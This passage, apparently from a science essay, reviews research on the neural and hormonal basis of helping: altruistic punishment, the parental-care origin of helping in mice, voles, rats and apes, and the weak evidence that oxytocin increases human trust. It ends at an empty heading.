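Paying to punish cheats is called altruistic punishment because of its effect, but the motive may not be altruistic. In 2004 Dominique de Quervain and colleagues scanned a small group of men who had trusted another player with their money in a version of the trust game. If the other player kept everything, they could punish him. The caudate, part of the striatum, was more active when the punishment would cost the cheat money than when it was only symbolic. Among the men who punished as hard as possible when it was free, those with more caudate activity spent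 more on punishment when they had to pay for it. The researchers concluded that people expect to enjoy punishing. If so, the striatum is active both when people feed the hungry and when they take revenge, and we can't tell from its activity whether a motive is kind.

Kidney donors provide another test, because if people refuse unfair offers for the good of others, donors should refuse them more often than most. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues found that 16 donors refused unfair offers no more often than 28 other people, though a study this small could have missed a modest difference. People who said they often did ordinary good deeds, such as holding doors open, refused more often, which suggests that they were following social norms. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran the public goods game in 16 cities. In some of them, including Athens and Muscat, players often punished those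 who had contributed more than they had, which is hard to explain as a defence of cooperation.

To see whether altruistic punishment differs from plain retaliation in the brain, Boccadoro and colleagues compared the ultimatum game studies with 19 studies of provoked aggression, in which volunteers could, for example, blast an opponent with noise at no cost to themselves. The retaliation tasks consistently activated only one area, towards the back of the middle cingulate, and the ultimatum game did not consistently activate it. But the two sets of tasks differ in many ways besides motive, and Boccadoro and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two kinds of punishment is partly artificial.

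Bystanders have less reason for revenge than victims do, but in a 2004 experiment by Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, about 60% of onlookers paid to punish someone who had shared less than half of his money with another person. Eric Pedersen and colleagues later argued that such experiments encourage punishment by giving people little else to do, and found that onlookers rarely punished once they had removed such features.

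This kind of punishment also seems to be rare outside the laboratory. In 2012, the philosopher Francesco Guala reviewed anthropologists' accounts of small societies and found that people mostly dealt with cheats through gossip, ridicule and exclusion, which required little sacrifice from each person. That year, Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis published an experiment in which actors dropped litter or blocked the escalator at an Athens metro station. Few bystanders said anything. In a later experiment in Germany, bystanders seemed to prefer a punishment that required less sacrifice, withholding help when the person who had littered needed it.

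## Does helping grow out of parental care and attachment?

Some researchers think that helping others grew out of parental care, which is much older in mammals than giving to charity or punishing cheats. In 1908 the psychologist William McDougall traced all tender feeling to a parental instinct. Frans de Waal, Daniel Batson and Stephanie Preston have each defended later versions of the idea. They suggest that parents already had brain circuits that made them notice a helpless infant, go to it and find caring for it rewarding, and that other individuals in need came to activate the same circuits.

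It is easier to explain why animals help their own young than why they help anyone else. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping tends to spread when

r × B > C

Here B is the benefit to the recipient and C the cost to the helper, both counted in surviving offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For a parent and its young, r is 0.5. The rule favors a mother giving up the chance of one future pup to save three living ones, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 1. For an unrelated adult, r is about zero, so the rule gives no reason to help.

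But animals don't calculate relatedness (r). A parent responds to cues, such as a cry or a smell, and if a distressed adult gives off similar cues, the parent's circuits may respond to the adult too. That tendency could survive if helping takes little effort and carries little risk, or if the adults an animal meets are usually relatives or likely to help in return. In 2013 Preston argued that people should therefore help most readily when a situation resembles an infant's emergency, with a vulnerable victim, an immediate need and an obvious way to help. The hypothesis also predicts that some of the same brain cells are involved in caring for young and in helping adults.

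### Cells that replace attack with care

Researchers know most about parental care in laboratory mice. Virgin females usually look after any pups they find, but virgin males usually attack them. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) followed males after mating. Those tested in the first 12 days still attacked pups. By days 17 to 20, just before their own pups were due, none attacked pups and half cared for them. By days 25 to 27, all cared for them.

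Virgin males already seem to have a circuit for care. Males detect chemical signals from pups with the vomeronasal organ, a second organ of smell. When Wu and colleagues tested virgin males without a working vomeronasal organ, far fewer attacked the pups, and many groomed them and carried them to the nest.

The team then looked for the cells responsible and found them in the medial preoptic area (MPOA), part of the hypothalamus. Many of the cells there that became active during care contained galanin, a chemical messenger. To test whether mice need these cells to care for pups, the researchers used a virus that made the cells produce a toxin, which killed about 60% of them on average. Virgin females that lost more than half stopped caring for pups, and many attacked them. Among mated males that lost more than half, 2 of 14 cared for pups, compared with 9 of 12 in the control group. Most mothers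 with losses this large did not carry their pups back to the nest, but neither mothers nor fathers began to attack. Mating therefore seems to suppress attacks in some other way.

Switching the cells on had the opposite effect. The researchers gave the galanin cells of six virgin males a light-sensitive protein and shone light on the cells through an optical fibre whenever a male touched a pup with its snout. The males attacked in 18 of 19 trials with the light off and in 2 of 18 with it on. With the light on, they also groomed the pups for long periods, although they didn't build nests or crouch over them.

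### Separate outputs for grooming and motivation

Galanin cells send signals to about 20 other brain areas, with mostly different cells serving each one. Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, tested three of these connections one at a time. To measure motivation, they put a barrier in the cage and counted how often a mouse climbed over it to reach pups.

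| Where the cells send signals | Effect of activating the connection | Effect of inhibiting it in virgin females |
|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain | More grooming of pups, and fewer attacks by virgin males | Less grooming |
| Ventral tegmental area, the source of dopamine for the reward system | More climbing to reach pups | Less climbing |
| Medial amygdala | Less fighting between males, and less interest in a male intruder among females | No clear effect |

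When Kohl and colleagues increased virgin males' motivation to reach pups, the males climbed the barrier more often and then attacked the pups on the other side. The drive to approach an infant is therefore separate from treating it kindly, even within this one circuit.

*Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) describes other cells, in the neighbouring bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, that make mice attack pups. These cells and the cells that promote care inhibit each other, so one group tends to dominate, and a mouse's reproductive state affects which one. Food deprivation can also make virgin female mice attack pups, unless they have already spent time with pups. *Agouti integrates environmental cues to regulate paternal behaviour* reports that in African striped mice, whose males often care for young, males kept alone after weaning cared for pups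 more, and males in crowded groups killed them more.

Caring can be strongly rewarding. Female rats will press a lever to get pups, and in one experiment they pressed more for pups than for cocaine. In virgin female mice learning to carry pups back to the nest, dopamine cells respond strongly to contact with a pup at first and less as the mice improve. This resembles a prediction error, which shrinks as a reward becomes expected. When researchers silenced the dopamine cells during contact, the mice were later worse at retrieving pups.

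Females that have never been pregnant can learn to care for pups by spending time with them, even after their ovaries or pituitary gland have been removed. This makes the parental-origin hypothesis more plausible, because a circuit that depended on the hormones of pregnancy could hardly explain why animals that are not parents help others.

### Human mothers and fathers

In 2017 Elseline Hoekzema and colleagues reported that brain scans of 25 women before and after their first pregnancy showed a loss of grey matter in regions that overlap with the mentalizing network. The loss was still visible two years later, and women with larger reductions reported stronger attachment to their babies. In 2025 a Spanish team that followed more than 100 women through pregnancy found that grey matter shrank by nearly 5% on average and partly recovered after the birth. Less grey matter doesn't necessarily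 mean less ability, since grey matter also thins during adolescence as the brain matures.

Hoekzema's group found no comparable change in first-time fathers. A later study of 40 fathers in Spain and the United States found small reductions in some of the same regions. Fathers don't go through pregnancy, so changes in their brains would need another cause, such as expecting or looking after a child.

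Eyal Abraham and colleagues tried to separate the effects of being a mother from those of doing most of the childcare. In 2014 they scanned the brains of 89 first-time parents as they watched videos of themselves with their babies. The amygdala responded more strongly in mothers who were the main carers than in fathers who helped them. It responded about as strongly in gay fathers raising a child without a mother as it did in the mothers. Fathers who spent more time on childcare also had a closer link between activity in the amygdala and in the superior temporal sulcus, which responds to other people's actions.

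Because of results like these, researchers increasingly think that caregiving itself changes the brain (Howard, 2026, *How caring for a child may reshape your brain*). The scans of fathers don't prove it, because men who choose to be the main carer may have differed beforehand. All these studies also measured how parents respond to their own child, and a parent could become devoted to a baby without becoming any kinder to other people.

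### Pair bonds in prairie voles

Attachment between adults may also draw on parental circuits. Prairie voles, small North American rodents, form lasting pairs, and both parents look after the young. To measure the bond, researchers tether a vole's partner at one end of a cage and a stranger of the partner's sex at the other, then time how long the vole huddles with each. A bonded vole huddles longer with its partner and often attacks strangers.

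For about 30 years the standard explanation of pair bonding centred on two closely related hormones, oxytocin and vasopressin. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* reports that prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in parts of the reward system than montane voles, which don't form pairs. Infusing oxytocin into a female's brain makes her form a preference for a male without mating with him, and blocking its receptors prevents the preference. In males, blocking vasopressin receptors before mating prevents both the preference for a partner and the attacks on strangers. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* links oxytocin's effects mainly to the female nucleus accumbens, in the ventral striatum, and vasopressin's to the male ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens.

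Researchers thought dopamine completed the bond. Mating releases it in the accumbens while the vole is smelling its partner, so the vole could learn to associate that individual with reward. In 2006 Brandon Aragona and colleagues reported that one type of dopamine receptor promotes the bond and another type opposes it. In males that had already bonded, the second type became more common and made them reject new females. On this account, dopamine would reinforce contact with one particular animal, much as it reinforces a mouse's interest in pups.

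### Voles without oxytocin receptors

Drugs can affect more than their target, so several laboratories used gene editing to breed voles with no working oxytocin receptors. For *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023), Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues made three separate lines and housed each animal with an unfamiliar mate for a week. Males and females from all three lines huddled with their partners about as much as ordinary voles did. In one line, the males showed no clear tendency to attack strangers more than their partners.

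The voles also looked after their pups, spending as much time in contact with them as ordinary parents did. The mothers could nurse, whereas mice without the receptor can't release milk and lose all their pups. But the mutant mothers raised fewer pups per litter to weaning and the pups weighed less, probably because the mothers released less milk.

Voles born without the oxytocin receptor still form bonds, but blocking the receptor with drugs in adults prevents bonding. Berendzen and colleagues offer three explanations. The drugs may act on other receptors. A brain that develops without the receptor may compensate for its absence. Or oxytocin may work through a vasopressin receptor, which it can also bind to. They found no increase in either hormone, but couldn't rule out subtler compensation. Removing the receptor from particular brain regions in adults would test the second explanation,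 and breeding voles that lack both receptors would test the third.

A week together may also have been long enough to hide a delay in bonding. Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, tested one of the mutant lines starting after less time together. Ordinary females prefer their partner after six hours and ordinary males after five days. The mutants showed no preference at those times, but females did after one day and males after seven. Even after forming a preference, mutant females were friendlier than ordinary females to an unfamiliar male when their partner was absent.

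The mutation impairs friendship more than pair bonding. Annaliese Beery's group housed voles of the same sex together, and The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* reports that the mutants were slower to make friends and lost track of them in a group. When they had to press a lever to reach another vole, they worked about as hard for a stranger as for their companion. The mutants also released less oxytocin in the nucleus accumbens, so extra oxytocin can't explain why they still form pair bonds. Zoe Donaldson, who studies vole attachment, warns that nobody knows how much a brain compensates for a gene it has lacked since birth.

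Oxytocin seems to speed up bonding and help keep bonds exclusive, but voles can bond without the oxytocin receptor. Jamieson and Kohl describe a similar pattern in parenting, where mice bred without oxytocin or its receptor take longer to start caring for pups but care almost normally once they have begun. Researchers disagree about whether oxytocin affects how people treat each other.

### Do rats rescue each other?

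If helping grew out of parental care, it should appear in animals with well-developed parental circuits, even if they can't reason much about other minds. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason tested this in rats. They shut a rat in a narrow plastic tube that opened only from the outside, and left its cagemate free in the same arena for an hour a day over 12 days. Of 30 free rats, 23 learned to open the door and did so regularly, compared with 5 of 40 whose tube was empty or held a toy rat. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the free rats opened both tubes and usually left some of the chocolate for their cagemates.

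The free rat may have opened the door because it wanted company. Ben-Ami Bartal's group had tried to rule this out by releasing the trapped rat into a separate compartment, and the free rats kept opening the door. But those rats had already learned to open it when doing so gave them company. In 2014, Alan Silberberg and colleagues used the separate compartment from the start, and their rats showed little interest in opening the door until doing so let the two animals meet. The freed rats also sometimes went back into the tube, so perhaps being inside wasn't very distressing.

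In 2015 Nobuya Sato and colleagues found that rats learned to open a door to let a soaked companion escape from water, which rats dislike. They did not open it when the companion was dry, as they should have if they only wanted company. Rats that had been soaked themselves learned faster. Silberberg's group later ran its own version and again concluded that rats open the door for contact. The dispute continues, and the desire to help and the desire for contact may well both be involved.

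A rat's upbringing affects which rats it will help. In 2014 Ben-Ami Bartal's group found that rats freed trapped strangers of their own strain, but not strangers of a strain they had never lived with. White rats raised from birth with black-and-white rats freed black-and-white strangers but not white ones. They helped the strain they had grown up with rather than the one they were genetically closest to, as we would expect if helping depends on attachment.

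### Food at another's expense

A desire for company can't explain why a rat would give up food to avoid hurting another. In 1959 Russell Church trained rats to press a lever for food, then made each press also shock a rat next door. The rats pressed less, but only temporarily. In 1964 Jules Masserman and colleagues found that some rhesus monkeys stopped pulling a chain that brought them food but shocked another monkey. One went without food for 12 days.

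Church's rats may simply have been frightened. Rats freeze when they hear another rat squeal, which stops them pressing levers. Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues avoided this problem in 2020 by giving rats two levers that both provided food. Once a rat showed a preference for one lever, pressing it also shocked a neighbouring rat. Many rats switched to the other lever, and those that had been shocked themselves switched more. Freezing wouldn't explain this, because a rat still had to press a lever to eat.

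The rats still avoided the harmful lever when it gave twice as much food as the other, but not when it gave three times as much. They avoided it less when the researchers inactivated the anterior cingulate cortex with a drug. This region contains the cells that Carrillo and colleagues found to respond both to a rat's own pain and to another rat's. The rats may therefore have switched levers because the neighbour's squeals upset them, without caring what happened to the neighbour.

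### Consolation in voles, apes and elephants

Some animals also comfort others after a bad experience. In 2016 James Burkett and colleagues separated pairs of prairie voles, gave one of them mild shocks out of its partner's sight, and reunited them. The partner groomed the shocked vole far more than it did after a separation without shocks, and its stress hormones rose to match the shocked vole's. Prairie voles groomed relatives and mates this way but not strangers, and the less social meadow vole did not do it at all. Blocking oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate stopped the extra grooming.

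That last result relied on a drug, so the doubts about the pair-bond drugs apply here too. But in 2022 a Japanese group reported that voles bred without the oxytocin receptor were slower to help a soaked companion, which supports a role for oxytocin in helping.

De Waal first described consolation in chimpanzees in the 1970s, and he places it in the layer above simple contagion in his Russian doll model. In 2010 Teresa Romero and colleagues analysed 3,003 cases in two captive groups. Chimpanzees mostly consoled relatives and friends, and females did it more than males, except for the highest-ranking males. Both patterns would be expected if consolation grew out of parental care, since chimpanzee mothers provide most of that care. Bystanders may also have a selfish reason to calm the loser of a fight, because losers sometimes attack whoever is nearby. Some studies found that victims scratched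 themselves less after being comforted, a sign of lower stress, but others found no effect.

In a 2013 study of young bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Zanna Clay and de Waal found that those raised by their mothers consoled others more often than orphans did. Bonobos that recovered quickly from their own upsets were also more likely to comfort others. This suggests that receiving care teaches an animal to manage its own distress, which makes it easier to approach others who are upset. But hunters had killed most of the orphans' mothers, so trauma as well as the lack of care could explain the difference.

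Asian elephants do something similar. Joshua Plotnik and de Waal watched 26 of them in Thailand for most of a year and reported in 2014 that when one became distressed, others came over, touched its face and mouth with their trunks and made soft sounds. They did this much more often than in comparable periods without a disturbance. The bystanders often raised their tails and spread their ears too, so they may have caught the distress themselves and been seeking comfort as well as giving it.

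### Mice and their unconscious companions

In 2025 two groups in Los Angeles reported that mice respond vigorously to an anaesthetised companion. Wenjian Sun and colleagues at the University of Southern California saw mice sniff and groom an unconscious partner and then, if it still didn't respond, bite its mouth and pull out its tongue. Pulling the tongue opened the airway, and partners treated this way woke sooner. The mice did this more for familiar partners and stopped once the partner moved. Oxytocin cells in the hypothalamus were necessary for the behaviour.

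Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) found much the same and traced it to the medial amygdala. Activity there differed depending on whether the companion was unconscious or awake and stressed. The mice also behaved differently, concentrating on the unconscious animal's face.

An anaesthetised mouse doesn't squeal or struggle, so the helper probably isn't catching its distress. That makes it harder to explain the helping as an escape from unpleasant signals than in the experiments with trapped or shocked rats. But the mice may not have known that the tongue was blocking the airway. They may have found a motionless companion strange and kept prodding it until it moved, which happened to help.

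### The parenting hub and distressed adults

Hong's group then tested the parental-origin hypothesis directly. Fangmiao Sun, Kayla Lim and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2026 as *Shared neural substrates of prosocial and parenting behaviors*. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* describes the work in four steps:

- The more time a mouse devoted to pups, the longer it tended to comfort a stressed adult, and general sociability didn't explain the link.
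- Some cells in the MPOA, the area that contains the galanin cells, became active when a mouse met a stressed adult.
- When the researchers silenced the cells that had been active during contact with pups, the mice comforted stressed adults less.
- A pathway from the MPOA to the dopamine system increased or decreased both behaviours, depending on whether the researchers activated or suppressed it. Both behaviours also released dopamine in the accumbens.

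The third step matters most because it showed that mice needed cells chosen for their response to pups in order to comfort adults. Overlapping activity alone could arise because both tasks involve grooming.

This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding by Kohl and colleagues that galanin cells in the MPOA barely responded to adults. Activating these cells' connection to the dopamine source also did not change how mice treated adult intruders. One possible explanation is that a healthy intruder, unlike a stressed cagemate, doesn't need help. Another is that the cells shared by parenting and helping are not mainly galanin cells, since the MPOA contains many other types. Jamieson and Kohl describe the result as a "partial overlap" between the cells for parenting and those for helping.

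Shared cells don't prove which behaviour came first. The MPOA also contains cells active during mating, and in marmosets some of these are also active during parenting, so the MPOA may contribute to many kinds of social contact. Comparisons across species would test the parental hypothesis better. For example, if it is correct, species that look after their young for longer should console adults more, after allowing for how closely the species are related.

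Helping can also arise through a route other than the MPOA. In *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied mice that groomed cagemates in pain and licked their injuries. They traced this behavior to vasopressin, which hypothalamic cells release into the central amygdala. Cells in the central amygdala then activate the same dopamine source that the parental circuit uses. The two routes may share only this last stage, which makes helping rewarding.

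Parental circuits may also overlap with those for receiving comfort. Jamieson and Kohl describe a part of the thalamus that passes on signals from pups' cries and suckling. In *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*, the same area was more active in stressed mice comforted by a companion than in uncomforted ones.

### Concern for another or relief for oneself?

An animal that comforts another may want the other to feel better, or may want to stop feeling bad itself. Batson separated these motives in people by giving them an easy way to leave, and similar tests could work in animals.

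| Change to the situation | A helper seeking relief should | A helper concerned for the other should |
|---|---|---|
| Give the helper an easy exit | Leave | Stay and help |
| Calm the helper with a drug | Help less | Still help, if it can still notice the need |
| Mask the other's cries and smell, but leave it trapped | Stop helping | Go on helping, if it knows the other is trapped |
| Free the other, but keep playing its recorded cries | Keep trying | Stop |

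In 2016 Ben-Ami Bartal's group ran the second test by giving rats midazolam, a sedative that reduces anxiety. The treated rats mostly stopped freeing trapped cagemates but still opened a tube of chocolate, so they weren't too drowsy to work the door. Their own distress apparently contributed to their helping. But concern for another might need some distress to trigger it, just as a smoke alarm may wake a parent who then runs to save a child.

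Geng's experiments suggest that mice may help others to relieve their own stress. According to the commentary *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, grooming reduced stress in both animals. The researchers also activated the connection from the central amygdala to the dopamine source in mice that could perceive a distressed cagemate only through a divider and couldn't groom it. The observers' stress hormone levels still fell. Helping therefore seems to soothe the helper directly, and a mouse might learn to do it for that reason alone. But a mouse that cared about its companion could also feel better after helping, so we can't infer the motive from lower stress.

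The last two tests in the table are more informative because they separate the other animal's welfare from the signs of it that the helper perceives. They are also harder, because the helper has to know that a silent companion is still trapped or that a crying one is already free. A rat that failed them might still care about its companion but be unable to work out what the companion needs.

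## Does oxytocin make people more trusting or kind?

Oxytocin speeds up pair bonding in voles. In women it makes the womb contract during labour and releases milk during breastfeeding. Since 2005 many researchers have thought it makes people trust one another, and popular writers have called it the "love hormone" and the "moral molecule". Most of the evidence comes from giving volunteers oxytocin as a nasal spray, and interest in the spray began largely with one experiment in Zurich.

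### The Zurich experiment

Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, gave male students a spray that contained either 24 international units of oxytocin or none. Neither the students nor the experimenters knew which. Fifty minutes later, the students played the trust game for real money. Each investor had 12 monetary units and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 to an anonymous trustee, who decided how much to return. Investors played four times, each with a different trustee, and learned their earnings only at the end.

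The 29 investors who had taken oxytocin sent 9.6 units on average, and the 29 who had taken the placebo sent 8.1, a difference the researchers put at 17%. Thirteen of the oxytocin group sent everything every time, compared with six of the placebo group. When other students played a version in which a random process copying the trustees' decisions set the return, the oxytocin and placebo groups both sent 7.5 units on average. Kosfeld and colleagues concluded that oxytocin helps people accept the risk that another person will betray them, rather than making them bolder in general.

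Even this experiment gave no evidence that oxytocin makes people kinder. The trustees decided whether to share, and those who had taken oxytocin returned no more than the others.

The evidence for greater trust was also thin. The *p* value of .029 came from a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. A two-sided test would double it to about .058, just above the usual threshold of .05. Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022) add in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* that the claim about betrayal requires directly comparing oxytocin's effect in the trust game with its effect in the random version. In the published averages, oxytocin made a difference of 1.5 units in the trust game and none in the random version. That gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in five.

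### Small studies and unpublished results

*Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* (Nave, Camerer and McCullough, 2015) found six later experiments that combined the spray with the trust game. Several reported an effect, but under different conditions. In 2008 Thomas Baumgartner and colleagues scanned 49 people and found almost no difference at first (7.75 units sent with oxytocin and 7.64 without). After the researchers told everyone that half their partners had kept the money, the placebo group sent less and the oxytocin group didn't. A repeat with 40 people found no such pattern. In a 2010 experiment, oxytocin raised transfers to partners whom the researchers had described as reliable, but it raised them most when the partner was a computer, which is hard to reconcile with the Zurich result. In a 2014 experiment, oxytocin made women less trusting.

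Results like these can easily arise by chance. If researchers make ten independent comparisons and the drug does nothing, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Nave and colleagues pooled seven experiments, including the original, with a total of 481 people. The average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.28. A single study would need more than 400 people to detect an effect even at the top of that range.

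Few oxytocin studies of any kind come close to that size. Quintana (2020), in *Most oxytocin administration studies are statistically underpowered*, calculated the power of 107 oxytocin studies, meaning their chance of detecting a real effect. The average was 12%, so a typical study would miss a real effect nearly nine times out of ten. Studies that do find one tend to exaggerate it, because in a small sample only a large difference reaches significance. Null results are also uninformative, even when pooled. None of 26 meta-analyses that found no significant effect could rule out an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

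In *Is there a Publication Bias in Behavioural Intranasal Oxytocin Research on Humans?*, Lane, Luminet and colleagues (2016) compared their Belgian laboratory's publications with the results of all eight of its studies, which covered 453 people and 25 tasks. Oxytocin had an overall effect on only one task, in which 60 men answered questions about their sexual habits and fantasies and handed in the answers in an envelope they could seal and tape. Eighty percent of the placebo group did both, compared with 7% of the oxytocin group. But the experimenters had known who got which spray. When they repeated the task twice without knowing this, in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, the effect disappeared.

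Of the five papers the laboratory had published, only one reported a null result. Journals had rejected its manuscripts on conformity and on compassion. In one of its studies, men given oxytocin reported slightly less compassion, sympathy and willingness to help than the other men, though none of these differences was reliable. Across all the psychological tasks, oxytocin's average effect was 0.003 standard deviations. Other laboratories may have published a larger share of their results. Quintana found signs of missing null results in only three of 18 meta-analyses.

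### How much of the spray reaches the brain?

A nasal dose of 24 units is roughly 40 micrograms, about as much oxytocin as a person's pituitary gland contains. Leng and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.002% of a nasal dose reaches the fluid around the brain, which would be less than a billionth of a gram. Injecting about that much directly into a mouse's brain can change its behavior, but a human brain is about 3,000 times heavier.

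Researchers have given macaques chemically labelled oxytocin to distinguish it from the animals' own. In two monkeys given more than three times the usual human dose, they found it in the brainstem but not in the amygdala, where many researchers think it acts. In the one human study that measured oxytocin in cerebrospinal fluid after a nasal spray, levels hadn't risen at 45 or 60 minutes. They were 64% higher at 75 minutes, but that figure comes from only three people. Most experiments begin testing around 45 minutes after the spray.

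The spray raises oxytocin in the blood far above normal, so it could affect behaviour by acting outside the brain. Brain scans show that both the spray and oxytocin given into a vein change activity in the amygdala. The effect also depends on the dose. In one imaging study, 12 units did not change the amygdala's response to fearful faces, 24 units weakened it and 48 units strengthened it.

Studies of people's own oxytocin avoid the problem of delivery, but many measure the hormone inaccurately. Many laboratories skip a step that removes other proteins from blood samples, so their readings are about a hundred times too high and don't track the true level. A genetic meta-analysis of more than 8,000 people found no link between empathy and the most studied variant of the oxytocin receptor gene.

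### The replication of 2020

Ernst Fehr, the senior author of the Zurich paper, later tested its result again with Carolyn Declerck and colleagues. Their study, *Oxytocin and Trust*, was a registered report, meaning that a journal approved the methods before they collected any data. They thought some of the follow-ups might have failed because the players had never met, whereas the Zurich students had sat around tables together for five minutes before the game.

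The team tested 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp. In one condition, men sat in groups of eight at a table, filled in questionnaires and then played with one of the other seven. In the other, they sat in private cubicles and never met. The first condition resembles the Zurich set-up, but Kosfeld and colleagues told their students that they would not play with anyone from their own table.

Oxytocin made no difference among the men who had met, although the study had more than a 95% chance of detecting the expected effect. The researchers concluded that they could no longer endorse the general claim that oxytocin increases trust. Meeting may have had the opposite of its intended effect, because men who had met reported feeling less connected to one another than men who hadn't.

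Oxytocin seemed to increase trust among the men in cubicles who had scored low on a trust questionnaire two weeks earlier. The researchers hadn't predicted this and advised caution. Many other reported effects had also appeared only in a subgroup, so this one needed to be tested separately.

### Two newer tests

Two teams have since followed up the 2020 result. Kroll and colleagues ran another registered report, which tested the general claim and whether the effect depended on how trusting people already were. *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (2026), by Vogt, Bengart and colleagues including Declerck and Fehr, tested only men who had scored low on trust. The researchers fixed their hypothesis in advance and had the men play anonymously.

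| | Kroll and colleagues | Vogt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New participants | 211 | 359 men |
| Selected for low trust | No | Yes |
| Result in the new data | No evidence of an increase | About 15% more money sent |
| Participants added from the 2020 study | 321 | 219 low-trust men |
| Result in the combined data | No effect of a meaningful size (532 people) | 16.9% more money sent (578 men) |

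Kroll and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether the data could rule out every effect larger than a chosen size. The combined data ruled out such effects, though their own data did not. They concluded that any effect is too small for most laboratories to study.

The two average results are compatible because the teams sampled different people. If a third of people have low trust and send 15% more after oxytocin, and everyone else is unaffected, the average would rise by only 5%. In the Zurich experiment, a 17% rise was about half a standard deviation, so a 5% rise would be about 0.15 standard deviations. According to *Advances in the field of intranasal oxytocin research*, reliably detecting even 0.2 standard deviations with a standard two-sided test takes 788 people.

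The main disagreement is over whether oxytocin's effect depends on a person's usual level of trust. Kroll and colleagues tested for this and found no evidence. But this test was weaker than their main one, because comparing the effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as measuring the overall effect. It also matters which of the 2020 participants they added to their data. If these were the men who had met, for whom Declerck's team found no effect, the combined data would provide little evidence about anonymous play.

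Vogt and colleagues tested no trusting men, so their experiment can't show that oxytocin works only on distrustful ones. Within their sample, the least trusting men responded no more than the rest. The combined figure of 16.9% is probably too high, because it includes the men whose results suggested the hypothesis. The new data alone give about 15%, which is a fairer estimate.

The game itself could make oxytocin seem to work only on distrustful people, even if it affected everyone's willingness to trust, because someone who already sends everything can't send more. Kroll and colleagues pointed out to their reviewers that an effect is hard to detect when many people on placebo choose the maximum.

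Nobody knows why the spray would work on distrustful men. In the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, Fehr suggests that oxytocin may strengthen the expectation that others will cooperate, or reduce the fear of being cheated. The 2005 data count against the first idea, since investors who had taken oxytocin expected no more money back than the others did. Vogt and colleagues' finding also applies only to men, and the title of their 2025 working paper had "humans" where the published version has "men".

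The 15% increase is the best evidence so far that the spray can affect trust. Next, a laboratory with no stake in the original claim should test trusting and distrustful people of both sexes in the same experiment.

### Loyalty to one's own group

Some researchers think that oxytocin makes people kinder only to their own side. In 2010 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that men who had taken it gave more to a fund that helped their own team, but did not give more to one that also hurt a rival team. A year later, his group reported that it made Dutch men favour people with Dutch names over people with German or Arab names in imaginary life-or-death dilemmas. The idea fits with animal research. A ewe that has just given birth accepts her own lamb and drives others away, and oxytocin helps keep voles' bonds exclusive.

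But these experiments date from a period when samples were small, and the later evidence is weak. *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants' responses to outgroup acceptance* found a few differences when Black volunteers were accepted or rejected by people of another group, but none remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

### Sharper attention to social cues

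Simone Shamay-Tsoory and Ahmad Abu-Akel proposed in 2016 that oxytocin makes social cues stand out more by affecting the dopamine system. A friendly face would seem more inviting and a hostile one more threatening, which would explain why oxytocin spray sometimes seems to increase trust and sometimes envy or gloating. Leng and colleagues object that the theory assumes that all these reported effects are real. The theory is also hard to refute, since any result fits if researchers can decide afterwards whether the cues were friendly.

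More direct tests don't support it. Oxytocin helped volunteers unlearn a fear of pictures that had been paired with electric shocks, but it helped as much with non-social pictures as with faces. When Lane and colleagues pooled the tasks in their files that related to attention to social cues, the average effect was −0.01 standard deviations.

The spray doesn't reliably improve people's understanding of others either. In 2007 Gregor Domes and colleagues gave it to 30 men, who then scored about 27 out of 36 on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, compared with 26 after a placebo. Later studies found no overall improvement, and people did worse in one of them.

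Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, describes a new study in which oxytocin spray raised donations among people who had had harder childhoods. Like the effect in distrustful men before Vogt and colleagues tested it, this is a subgroup finding that needs the same kind of test.

### The autism trial

Many doctors had already given oxytocin to autistic children when Sikich, Kolevzon and colleagues ran the largest trial of the treatment, reported in *Intranasal Oxytocin in Children and Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2021). They randomly assigned 290 autistic people aged 3 to 17 to daily oxytocin or a placebo for 24 weeks. The target dose was 48 units a day, twice the single dose used in most laboratory studies. Parents or guardians rated the children's social withdrawal on a scale from 0 to 39.

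Scores fell by 3.7 points with oxytocin and by 3.5 with the placebo. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 1.5 points in oxytocin's favour to 1.0 against it. The researchers had decided in advance that a benefit would need to be about 5 points to matter to patients, so the trial ruled out a useful average effect on this measure. Scores also improved in the placebo group, so a trial without one could easily have made the spray look effective.

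A smaller trial, *The effect of oxytocin nasal spray on social interaction in young children*, gave 87 autistic children oxytocin or a placebo for 12 weeks and also found no overall effect. Caregivers reported some improvement in those aged 3 to 5, but clinicians' ratings showed none. Younger children may respond differently, or this subgroup result may fail to replicate, as others have.

### What oxytocin does in people

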